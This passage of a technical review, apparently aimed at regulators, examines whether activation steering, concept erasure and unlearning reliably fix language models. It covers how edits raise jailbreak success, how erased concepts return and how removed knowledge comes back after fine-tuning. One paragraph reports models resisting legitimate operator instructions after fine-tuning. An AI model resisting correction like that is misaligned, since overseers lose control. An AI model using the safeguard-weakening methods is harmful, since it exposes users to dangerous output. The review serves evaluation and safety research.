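The negative result is stronger because the researchers built the truthfulness vector from the same hazards they tested it on, which should have helped it, and it still left three-quarters of the misses uncorrected. The trial is reasonable evidence that a simple edit at one layer does not repair this kind of error in a model of this size, but weak evidence about better autoencoders, more capable concept-bottleneck models or edits across many layers.

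### Guide Labs' own demonstration

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports a much better result for the same model, Steerling-8B. On harmful requests about subjects such as weapons and self-harm, changing concept values reduced the share of harmful answers from 80 to 29 percent. Guide Labs says fine-tuning on 10,000 examples produced a smaller improvement, but it fine-tuned a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

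The edit both weakened the concepts behind a harmful answer and copied the concept values of the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the harmful request. This is an easier problem than triage because every request in the test called for a refusal, so the same change was right every time. A triage model has to warn some patients and reassure others.

The demonstration therefore shows that concept edits can have a large effect on Steerling-8B's behavior, though the triage trial alone might suggest otherwise. It does not show that the edited model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would score zero, the best possible score. Guide Labs reports no test on harmless requests and no comparison with random concepts, and acknowledges that it has only begun to stress-test the method.

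### What random-direction controls can rule out

If a random direction of the same size changes about as many answers as the real one, the choice of direction doesn't explain the result. Without this control, the triage researchers might have credited the hazard concepts with 17 corrections. At strength 5, the truthfulness vector fixed 10 more cases than it broke, while a random direction broke 6 more than it fixed. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could repeat the comparison at strength 10, so the trial's best result has no control.

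The comparison also has to be fair. A developer who tries many layers and strengths for the real vector but only one for the random vector gives the real one an advantage. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) avoids this by giving all the vectors the same length and choosing their settings by the same procedure. The test used mathematics problems in 12 languages, with these average scores:

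| Vector | Average score |
|---|---|
| The language of the problem | 65.87 |
| The most similar other language | 63.59 |
| Random directions | 62.43 |
| The least similar language | 62.10 |

The matching vector scored about 3.4 points higher than the random ones, and a provider could attribute only that difference to the language.

A random direction can be too weak a control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost at right angles to the direction for any particular concept, so it may affect little that the model uses. The vector for a real but unrelated concept is a stricter control.

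Another useful comparison is a fixed boost to one answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that if a steering vector aligns with the difference between two answer labels, adding it has the same effect as adding a constant to one label's score. In the screening tool, such an edit would make "yes" more likely for every applicant without changing how the model processes a résumé.

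### Error correction in larger models

An edit can easily beat a random direction and still fail as a correction. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, 2026) studied mathematics problems in which a model does the arithmetic correctly but writes one wrong plus or minus sign. They tested five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, so their results also address the objection that the triage models were too small. They recorded their predictions and pass marks before scoring the new test cases.

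The researchers found a direction for "minus" in each model and subtracted it at the layers that contributed most to the sign. On new cases, the edit flipped between 4 and 93 percent of the wrong minus signs, depending on the model and type of problem. Across the whole experiment, subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923.

The 93 percent result came from Llama 3.3 70B, where the edit flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in calculus problems. But it also flipped all 24 correct minus signs in those problems, and 131 of 138 correct ones in a set of matrix problems. The direction represented "minus" regardless of whether the sign was correct. If a provider reported only the wrong signs that changed, the edit would look like an excellent fix.

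In Phi-4, the smallest of the five models, the same edit flipped only about 4 percent of wrong minus signs, although the researchers had located the sign decision at least as precisely as in the other models. Phi-4 spreads the decision across about 15 layers and favors its chosen sign by a wide margin. A provider can therefore find where a model makes a decision and still be unable to change it there.

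Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, failed to correct any wrong answers to trivia questions by editing activations. They trained probes to detect when a model would answer wrongly, then used the probes to find a direction to add to or subtract from the activations. They tested this edit at six strengths in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. They changed only one layer at one position, so a broader edit might have worked. Some errors may also have been impossible to fix this way, because no edit along a truth direction can supply a fact the model never learned.

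Corrections are easier when the cause of an error is obvious. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), participants used steering to correct individual predictions, including one that was wrong because of misleading text on an image. The experimenters had designed the failures, and participants could try again until the prediction changed. People correcting a deployed model don't have this feedback, because nobody has yet identified which answers are wrong.

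### Erased concepts that return in image generators

For image generators, concept erasure means any method that stops a model from producing a chosen object, person or style, a looser definition than the mathematical one in LEACE. Many of these methods change the weights instead of the activations. The results are still relevant because a provider might claim that either kind of edit has removed the concept.

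*M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports tests of three methods for erasing concepts from the image generator Stable Diffusion. With ordinary prompts, the target concept appeared in about 96 percent of tests without erasure and in 15 to 27 percent after it, depending on the method. With prompts designed to bring the concept back, two of the methods failed far more often. The third, whose developers had trained it against such prompts, performed about as well as it had with ordinary prompts.

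*EMMA* (2025) tested five concept-erasure methods on objects, celebrities, art styles, copyrighted material and sexual content. The methods struggled to block an erased concept when the prompt referred to it without naming it. They also sometimes prevented the model from producing a different concept that looked similar.

Developers' own tests can miss these failures if they only ask for the concept by name. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing as many as 100 celebrities with little damage to others, but its test for erased objects used a single prompt asking for a photo of the object. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that tests should also cover narrower and combined concepts. For example, if a developer claims to have erased "vehicle", the model should no longer draw a car or a small red car.

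These results are relevant to the EU's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. If an erased concept of this kind still appeared in response to 15 percent of ordinary requests, a user could get a banned image after a handful of attempts. The provider would need other safeguards, such as a filter on the finished images, before it could credibly claim to have fixed the problem.

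## Before-and-after comparisons of what else an edit changes

An edit can succeed at its task and still make a model worse at something else, as when the hiring edit lowered one model's MMLU score and the triage edits broke some correct detections. Researchers look for such side effects by running the original and edited models on the same inputs and comparing behavior the edit wasn't meant to change. Much of this work concerns refusal, because edits unrelated to safety can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests.

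### Why one edit affects several behaviors

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the activation's component along a refusal direction r is above 2. Let r be (1, 0), so the component is the activation's first number. A harmful request produces the activation (4, 2), and the model refuses it. A developer then adds a steering vector v = (−3, 4) to make the model's answers less formal. The activation becomes (1, 6), so the model now answers the harmful request.

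The dot product of the two directions predicts this result. For any activation h:

r·(h + v) = r·h + r·v

Here r·v is −3, so the edit lowers the refusal component by 3 on every input. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is −3/5, or −0.6. Directions for learned concepts can overlap much more than random directions, which barely overlap. The effect also grows with the vector's length, so a vector of length 50 lowers the refusal component by 5 even when the cosine similarity is only −0.1.

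The developer could first subtract the part of v that lies along r, which turns (−3, 4) into (0, 4). Adding this to the activation gives (4, 6), with the refusal component still at 4. But the activation then passes through the later layers. Suppose one of them subtracts half of the second number from the first. Without the edit, (4, 2) becomes (3, 2), and the model refuses. With the edit, (4, 6) becomes (1, 6), and the model answers.

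### Nine steering vectors and their effect on refusal

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built vectors for nine behaviors, including openness, short-sightedness and sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user). They avoided behaviors explicitly linked to refusal. They added each vector to six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then submitted harmful requests with and without simple jailbreak prompts. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of these requests that drew a harmful answer.

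Depending on the behavior, steering raised this rate by up to 57 percentage points or cut it by up to 50. An increase of 57 points would take a model from 4 percent to 61 percent. The large changes came with jailbreak prompts. On plain harmful requests, the change was usually less than 15 points.

A behavior's name did not reliably predict how steering toward it would affect attacks. Steering toward sycophancy and openness generally made attacks more successful, as one might guess, but steering toward coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them less successful. Someone who measured only attack success would see the last of these as a safety improvement and miss that it also made the models refuse many more harmless requests.

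Overlap with the refusal direction predicted the vectors' effects much better. In five of the six models, it accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation in those effects under one type of jailbreak prompt. In the smallest model, it accounted for almost none of the variation under that prompt type, but the relationship was strong under the other conditions. A provider can compute this overlap before running any safety tests, and a large negative value is a good reason to expect that the edit will make the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

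Removing the overlap solved only part of the problem. When Li and colleagues subtracted the refusal component from each vector, the average change in attack success typically shrank by only 15 to 25 percent. In Qwen 2.5 14B, with one type of jailbreak prompt, the change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The researchers suggest two reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, of which they removed one, and later layers may recreate the removed component, as in the example above.

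The paper's tests of general ability are less convincing. It describes performance as virtually unchanged, with shifts typically below 5 points, but Llama 2 7B lost up to 8.5 points on MMLU and Qwen 2.5 7B gained up to 12.3. On a trivia test, each of the four Qwen models kept the same score, to a tenth of a point, under every reported vector and strength. That is surprising for vectors that changed refusal so much, and may mean the steering was not active during the trivia test. A regulator who receives a table of unchanged scores should ask for proof that the edit was active during the tests.

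### Vectors built from harmless data

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two edits built from harmless examples on three open models from 2023 and 2024. One, the compliance vector, came from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer. The other, the JSON vector, came from requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The researchers submitted 400 harmful requests without any jailbreak prompt, and the table shows how many drew harmful answers.

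| Model | No edit | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.0% | 20.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.2% | 15.5% | 25.5% |

Both edits did what the developer would want. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points, and the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests. But the side effects could far outweigh the benefit. In Llama 3, the compliance vector eliminated 2 refusals in 100 harmless requests but raised the number of harmful answers from 8 to 154 in 400.

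The edits also helped attackers who had no access to them. An automated jailbreak program that could only send prompts and read answers succeeded on 71 to 77 percent of requests against the original models. That rose to 80 to 90 percent with the JSON vector and 81 to 94 percent with the compliance vector.

Xiong and colleagues give two connected explanations. Safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, and the edits changed the models' predictions most there. Once an answer begins cooperatively, or with the opening bracket of a JSON file, the model tends to continue that way. The edits also moved the activations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones. In one late layer, about 60 percent of them crossed the line between the two groups. The researchers drew that line on a two-dimensional map, which distorts distances, so the percentage is only a rough indication.

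The JSON result is more troubling for a regulator, because few companies would think to repeat their safety tests after a formatting change. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model before release and again whenever the vector, its strength or its layers change. In a preliminary experiment, they also mixed harmful prompts into the data for the compliance vector, which reduced the damage and kept the benefit. They cite earlier work in which even random directions weakened safeguards, so safety tests of an edit also need to include a random direction as a control.

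### General ability, related behavior and robustness

Whether a tester finds an edit's side effects depends on which behaviors they test. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the edited model is still fluent and still does well on unrelated tasks. Control specificity means it keeps closely related behavior that the developer wants to preserve. Robust specificity means it keeps that behavior on unusual inputs, such as jailbreak prompts.

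They applied this to over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request, such as a question about making a prop knife for a play, because it resembles a harmful one. An edit should reduce these mistakes while the model still refuses harmful requests. The researchers compared five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the change from the unedited model in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

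| Method | Wrongly refused requests now answered (new dataset) | MMLU | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | +25 | −2 | −3 | −19 |
| Linear probe | +28 | −2 | −4 | −16 |
| Supervised steering vector | −1 | −11 | +2 | −12 |
| ReFT-r1, which combines probing and training | +21 | −1 | −2 | −17 |
| Partial orthogonalization | +35 | 0 | +2 | −14 |

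Using only the first four columns, a provider could make a good case for most of these edits, but the last column shows that every method made every model easier to jailbreak. Goyal and Daumé report a 35 to 55 percent drop in safe answers for Llama 3.1 8B, relative to the unedited model. That model gave safe answers to 55 percent of jailbreak attempts, and the edits reduced that share by 19 to 30 percentage points. Li and colleagues used a percent sign for percentage points, so a regulator comparing two providers' reports should ask for the original rates.

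Partial orthogonalization had the best overall balance, though no method was best on every model. It computes one direction for false refusal and another for true refusal, removes from the first any overlap with the second, and projects the remainder out of the activations. Difference of means reduced over-refusal slightly more on data like that used to build the edits. The supervised vector damaged general ability most, cutting Qwen 2.5 7B's MMLU score from 62 to 33 percent.

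For the other four methods, the table shows the versions trained on data that included refusals of harmful requests. Versions trained without the refusals gave similar results. Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason. In the model's activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lie much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests do. An edit that makes the model more willing to answer in that region will therefore affect both jailbreak and harmless requests. The same could happen to any safeguard that a developer tunes only on undisguised examples.

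### Seventeen datasets for side effects

An edit might disturb behaviors other than refusal. In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) assembled 17 datasets to cover more of them. Seven measure the behaviors they tried to steer, which were harmful answers, social bias and hallucination (false or unsupported statements). The other ten measure behaviors they did not try to steer, including sycophancy, claims to have human traits, moral judgment, political leaning and expert-level reasoning.

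One study scores each editing method on effectiveness and entanglement. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves; raising a fairness score from 60 to 80 percent, for example, counts as 0.5. Entanglement measures how far the scores on other behaviors move. In both models tested, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, projecting out a difference of means was both the most effective method and the most entangled. Affine concept editing, the type of edit used in the hiring trial, was less effective but had notably smaller side effects.

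That comparison favors the screening company's choice of method. But Siu and colleagues applied the projection at every layer and the affine edit at only one, so the difference may reflect where they made the edits. Karvonen and Marks applied their affine edit at every layer.

The side effects were mostly small on factual and reasoning tests, which earlier studies of refusal edits usually ran. They were larger on sycophancy and on claims to have human traits. Steering one of the three target behaviors also changed the others. A provider that reports only MMLU scores may therefore be testing one of the areas where side effects are least likely to appear. The results for social behaviors call for some caution because each test has only 110 prompts, so a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points.

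### Searching for side effects nobody predicted

All of these studies began with a list of behaviors to check. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that builds the list from the models' own answers.

The method groups a large set of prompts by topic and has the original and edited models answer every prompt. For each group, a separate language model receives about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ, for example that the edited model gives vaguer answers about people's careers.

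The method then tests the hypothesis on prompts from the same group that were not used to produce it. A second language model receives the hypothesis and one answer at a time, without being told which model wrote the answer, and scores how well the answer fits each side of the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is accurate, answers from the two models being compared should get different scores. A statistical test checks whether they do, with a correction for the number of hypotheses that keeps the expected share of false findings at 5 percent.

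Pope and colleagues first checked the method on differences they had created themselves, by instructing one copy of a model to adopt a persona. Across 36 personas and four runs of each, it always produced at least one hypothesis that described the persona, even though they excluded the group of prompts written for it. They then applied it to three real changes, with 200 hypotheses for each:

| Change to the model | Hypotheses confirmed, on average |
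|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 146 of 200 |
| Editing ten facts in the weights | 91 of 200 |
| Making the model forget Harry Potter | 11 of 200 |

The fact edits are the closest of the three to an embedded edit, because a formula determines the change to the weights. After an edit about Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model drifted into Albanian, Belarusian and Soviet politics on unrelated prompts, and it more often endorsed causing harm or deceiving people. A conventional personality test with yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change. In the Harry Potter comparison, none of the 135 hypotheses from personality prompts passed, which suggests that the method does not produce spurious differences when there are few real ones to find.

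Generating and checking a hypothesis costs about 9 cents, so 200 cost about $18, which even a small provider could afford. But the method covers only the prompts it is given, and it compares typical answers, so it can miss rare failures. If run on ordinary requests, it might have missed the jailbreak problems that Goyal and Daumé found. A confirmed hypothesis also tends to combine several differences, and some of its details may be wrong even if the whole is good enough to tell the models apart. None of the three cases Pope and colleagues tested was a steering vector. The screening company could still use the method on real applications and customer prompts, then write conventional tests for any differences it finds.

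### Edits that act only when needed

Supporters of steering can reply that many of these side effects come from applying an edit to every token, even when nothing is wrong. Siu and colleagues found some support for this. Applying an edit only when the activation resembled a stored example of the target behavior often reduced side effects considerably, with little loss of effectiveness. This conditional version produced most of the best trade-offs between the two in their study.

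Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, decide separately for each token whether to edit its activation. They train a classifier to separate honest from dishonest answers, which gives a direction and a boundary along it. They leave tokens above the boundary unchanged. For tokens below it, one method moves the activation's component along that direction to a fixed target, and the other reflects it across the boundary. If the boundary is at 5, reflection moves one token from 3 to 7 and another from 4.5 to 5.5, so the correction is larger for activations further below the boundary. The best settings multiplied this correction by 3 or 4.

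The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive of people in distress, then tried to restore honesty and compassion by steering. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 100. The MMLU columns show the change from the unsteered score of 82.2.

| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
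| No steering | 24 | 94 | | 25 | 88 | |
| Same vector on every token | 75 | 89 | −13 | 78 | 87 | −7 |
| Move to target | 77 | 87 | −16 | 75 | 91 | −4 |
| Reflect across boundary | 62 | 89 | −3 | 71 | 95 | 0 |

Reflection did far less damage to general knowledge than uniform steering, but it also restored less honesty. The honesty gap was wider in a second model, Qwen 3.6 27B, where reflection scored 54 and uniform steering scored 80, with equal coherence. Selective steering had a clearer advantage in long conversations, where uniform steering made the model repeat itself more. None of the methods measurably slowed the model.

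In the honesty test, moving tokens to a target lowered MMLU scores more than uniform steering did, even though it edited only some tokens. Herbster and colleagues traced this to the boundary between honest and dishonest activations. In Llama, ordinary text such as exam questions often fell on the dishonest side, so the method changed tokens that didn't need correcting. The hiring edit could have a similar weakness. It changes every activation whose race component isn't already at the midpoint between the two groups, and text unrelated to applicants may not be at that midpoint.

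A gate that opens by degrees avoids a sharp boundary. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier at each layer on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. Its output, a number g between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the edit for each token:

new activation = (1 − g) × original + g × steered

In Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary steering reduced toxic output from 29.4 to 14.2 percent, and adding the gate reduced it further, to 9.8 percent. MMLU fell from 74.2 to about 73 in both cases. The scores are similar partly because the researchers chose settings that kept the loss within 3 percent, so the fair conclusion is that the gate removed more toxicity for about the same drop in MMLU. An older conditional method did nearly as well in this model, with 11.1 percent toxic output and no loss on MMLU, but the gate was clearly better in the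 two smaller models.

These results address the objection about coherence and general ability better than the one about safeguards, because the main tests in both papers did not measure whether a selective edit makes a model easier to jailbreak. A selective edit also depends on a classifier that determines when it is applied, and Goyal and Daumé's activation results suggest how that classifier could fail. If a disguised harmful request produces activations like those of a harmless one, the classifier may not trigger an edit meant to strengthen refusal, even though the edit is most needed for such requests.

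## Retraining trials of whether an edit survives fine-tuning

Developers often keep training a model after testing it, or let their customers do so. The screening company, for example, might fine-tune its edited model on new applications a few months after a regulator accepts the edit. Glass and colleagues saw refusals return after such training in a trial of five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They made two edited versions of each model, one that refused less often and one that gave shorter answers.

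They then trained copies of each version in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from prompts paired with finished answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, a second model trained on people's preferences scores them, and training adjusts the weights to raise the scores.

Neither dataset was meant to undo the edits. The supervised data contained 262,144 general examples, and the researchers estimate that about 0.1 percent of them, or roughly 260, were refusals. The RLHF prompts included a similarly small share of harmful requests, and the scoring model would give harmful answers to them a low score.

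### How much of the effect remained

Glass and colleagues measured persistence with a preservation score:

preservation = (before edit − after training) ÷ (before edit − after edit)

A preservation score of 1 means the edit kept its full effect, and a score of 0 means the behavior returned to its original level. Qwen3-14B refused 99 percent of harmful prompts before the edit, 12 percent after it and 86 percent after supervised training. Its score is (0.99 − 0.86) ÷ (0.99 − 0.12), or 0.15. The table gives refusal rates and scores for all five models, and its last column shows refusal rates for unedited models after the same supervised training.

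| Model | Before edit | After edit | Edit, then supervised training | Preservation, supervised | Preservation, RLHF | Supervised training without the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 0.38 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 0.47 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 0.56 | 1.01 | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 0.15 | 0.98 | 98% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | −0.04 | 0.89 | 79% |
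| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 0.31 | 0.98 | 94% |

The supervised score differed between the models by more than chance would explain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.23 for Qwen3-14B and 0.46 to 0.66 for Llama 3 8B. A provider therefore can't use a test on another model to show that its own edit will last.

SOLAR's edit still had an effect after supervised training, although its negative score suggests otherwise. The training made even the unedited SOLAR refuse more often, and the last column shows that the edited copy still refused 17 percentage points less than the unedited one. A regulator should compare the behavior with its original level to check whether it is still fixed, and with an unedited model given the same training to check whether the edit still has any effect.

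The brevity edit usually lasted better. It cut the average answer from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. The average was 68.6 tokens after supervised training, with a mean preservation score of 0.73, and 59.4 tokens after RLHF, with a mean score of 1.03. RLHF alone shortened the unedited models' answers only to 95.9 tokens, so most of the brevity came from the edit.

Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit erodes when the training data discourage the edited behavior. This conclusion fits the results because the supervised data contained refusals but little that directly discouraged short answers. But the researchers did not test this explanation by varying the number of refusals, and SOLAR's answers still returned to their original length after supervised training.

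The trial also does not show that RLHF is gentler than supervised training, because the two setups used different data and training settings. The supervised runs had more than twice as many training steps, and their learning rate was ten times as high, so each step could change the weights more.

### When the edit is present but the behavior returns

The simplest explanation for the refusals returning would be that training reversed the edit. Glass and colleagues checked this by comparing the weights before the edit, after the edit, and after training.

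The small matrix from the first section illustrates what the retraining trials tested. Multiplying dᵀ by the matrix W gives (2.2, 4.2) before the edit and (0, 0) after it. If later training changed this pair to (1.1, 2.1), it would have restored half of the original pattern. If training instead changed the pair to (0.42, −0.22), it would have changed the weights along the edited direction without reversing any of the edit, because the new pair is at a right angle to the original one (0.42 × 2.2 − 0.22 × 4.2 = 0).

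The real models came close to the second case. On average, training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random directions, but most of this change did not point back toward the original pattern. In the six runs that allowed a direct comparison, the change and the direction back toward the original pattern had an average cosine similarity of only 0.071. Across all 20 runs, training reversed at most 0.79 percent of the edit, and 0.09 percent on average.

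A weight inspection that tolerated such small changes would therefore miss the returning refusals. Requiring the weights to match the edited file exactly would be no better, because it would reject every retrained model, including those that still behaved as intended. The researchers found no significant correlation between how much of the direction's strength returned and how much of the behavior returned.

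Glass and colleagues suggest that the models learned to produce the behavior through a different internal mechanism. Suppose a model computes a refusal score by adding the activation's component along the edited direction to 0.2 times its component along a second direction, and refuses when the score is above 2. A harmful request produces components of 5 and 4, for a score of 5.8. The edit sets the first component to 0, so the score falls to 0.8 and the model answers. If training then raises the multiplier from 0.2 to 0.6, the score becomes 2.4 and the model refuses again, even though the edit is still in place.

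The researchers did not trace such a route in their models. They also measured only the two matrices per layer that contained the edit, with a measure that would miss a nonlinear reversal. But a study of factual edits supports the general idea. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) changed facts in models by editing their weights, then fine-tuned the models. When they trained only the layers they had not edited, many of the edits stopped working even though the edited weights could not change. Fewer edits failed when they trained every layer.

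If a fine-tuned model produces the behavior through a different mechanism, reapplying the same edit may not help. Glass and colleagues expect this but did not test it.

### Limits of the steering trial

The refusal edit removed a safeguard, whereas a regulator would usually want to add one. Supervised training then restored refusal, which the models' developers had originally taught them. An edit that strengthens refusal would have a different starting point, so this trial cannot show how long it would last.

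Like the refusal edit, the hiring edit suppresses something the model already does. If the screening company fine-tuned its model on past hiring decisions that favored one group, far more than 0.1 percent of the examples might work against the edit. Training on unrelated material might weaken the edit much less.

Glass and colleagues updated every weight during training, which they consider the worst case for an edit. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add to them. Glass and colleagues expect edits to remain in the weights under LoRA too, but that would not guarantee that the behavior stays fixed. If a customer keeps the added matrices in a separate file, an inspector who checks only the original file will find the edit untouched, even if the added matrices bring the old behavior back.

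Cheng and colleagues found that LoRA does not always preserve edits better than training every weight. On one of their two datasets, training every weight of Llama 2 reduced the success rate of factual edits by about three-quarters on average, while LoRA reduced it by about a quarter. In GPT-J, an older open model, training every weight reduced the success rate by less than 5 percent, while LoRA reduced it by about a fifth.

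The steering trial did not cover quantization either, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run. Glass and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantization restored knowledge a model was supposed to have lost, and warn that it might affect embedded edits similarly.

### Safety training can wear off too

A regulator should compare these results with how well other remedies last. One common remedy, fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests, can also fail to survive later training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two models extra safety training with either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until neither model gave harmful answers on their test. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer afterward.

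| Model and safety training | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 256 examples | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10,000 examples | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 256 examples | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 10,000 examples | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

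Before the extra safety training, the models gave harmful answers to only 6 or 7 percent of these requests. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples could therefore leave a model much less safe than it was before that training.

However, training all the weights cut one Llama model's MMLU score from 66.5 to 52.5, enough damage that a customer might reject the model. The corresponding Qwen model lost only 3 points, so general damage cannot explain the whole effect. LoRA barely changed MMLU scores after 100 examples, so its columns are a better guide to what a careful customer would see.

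In the steering trial's control, unedited models kept refusing after supervised training. Those results probably differ from these partly because of the training data. Glass and colleagues' training set contained about 260 refusals, while Guo and colleagues' contained none. Guo and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high.

Their models had kept the ability to refuse. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero after the 100-example training, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example training. Copying the final layer's activation from the safe model also restored almost all of the original preference for refusal. This is weaker evidence about where the change occurred, because the final activation largely determines the next word in any model.

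The effects of earlier and broader training may last longer. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to avoid harmful acts in simulated scenarios. One was only fine-tuned, while the other first went through midtraining, an intermediate stage in which it learned from documents about the intended principles. At the worst point during later harmless training, the version without midtraining had lost 88 percent of its improvement, and the version with it had lost 39 percent. Each result comes from a single run.

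Midtraining is not a reliable solution. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that small amounts of conflicting data later in training can override the motivation a model learned.

Reinforcement learning has produced some of the more encouraging results. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and caution, then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the reinforcement learning. On a medical test, the scores fell by 0.31 and 0.35 respectively, so the reinforcement learning gave little protection against the behavior the fine-tuning directly taught. The researchers acknowledge that any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had the same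 effect, because the comparison model had received none.

Further training does not always weaken an existing behavior. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) describes models that kept their trained behavior despite legitimate operator instructions, and in some conditions LoRA fine-tuning made them more resistant to such instructions. A provider therefore can't assume that fine-tuning will remove an unwanted behavior that an edit failed to correct.

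### Unlearning and data filtering

Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge, such as how to make a dangerous virus. Developers often test whether the knowledge seems gone and whether the model remains useful. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that they less often test whether the removal lasts.

When researchers fine-tune an edited model, the suppressed knowledge often returns. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) used three methods to suppress a model's answers to questions about hazardous biology. One of them, RMU, disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. After 200 steps of further training, nearly all of the lost performance had returned. For RMU and one other method, training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to restore it. The researchers'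 own method, K-FADE, withstood training on Wikipedia text better but failed when they trained the model on related biology papers.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples recovered the target knowledge in most of the unlearned models tested. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless training should not bring the information back in a model retrained without it. Regulators can use that as a benchmark when a provider claims to have removed knowledge from a model.

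Some newer methods last longer under retraining, including one that works by projection, as many activation-level edits do. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports that its method kept accuracy on the unlearned material below 40 percent after five rounds of retraining on similar data, compared with about 50 percent for most other methods. Random guessing would score about 35 percent, so the difference is meaningful but not large.

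*DurableUn* (2026) reports that after 50 steps of unrelated fine-tuning, accuracy on the material the model was supposed to forget rose from 2.8 to 43.6 percent with a standard method but fell from 4 percent to zero with the paper's own method. However, at the same settings, the model edited with the new method appears to score only 4.5 percent on the material it was supposed to keep, so it may pass the forgetting test only because it can answer almost nothing.

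*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) claims that its unlearning method makes hazardous knowledge harder to recover, not that it permanently deletes it. The paper compared several unlearning methods, starting from about the same accuracy on hazardous questions, and tried to recover the knowledge with steering and with further training. Its own method generally slowed the recovery, but strong enough attempts succeeded against every method.

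The most durable remedy in these studies is to keep the information out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such texts, more than ten times as many as safeguards added to finished models did.

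Filtering accounted for less than 1 percent of the computation used in training, but a provider with a finished model would have to train a new one to use this method. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt. Filtering is also better suited to removing knowledge than to removing a bias, because no identifiable set of documents teaches a model to favor some applicants over others.

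### Who trains the model after the fix

The best case is a provider that does all further training itself. It can finish that training before making the edit, or compute a new direction afterward, and then test the result. McKinney and colleagues found that reapplying K-FADE's original weight change after fine-tuning again suppressed much of the hazardous knowledge, even in models that had been trained on the hazardous texts. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that restoring refusals can also take little effort. Such a provider could reasonably promise to keep a behavior within a stated limit, since it can repair the model when the edit wears off.

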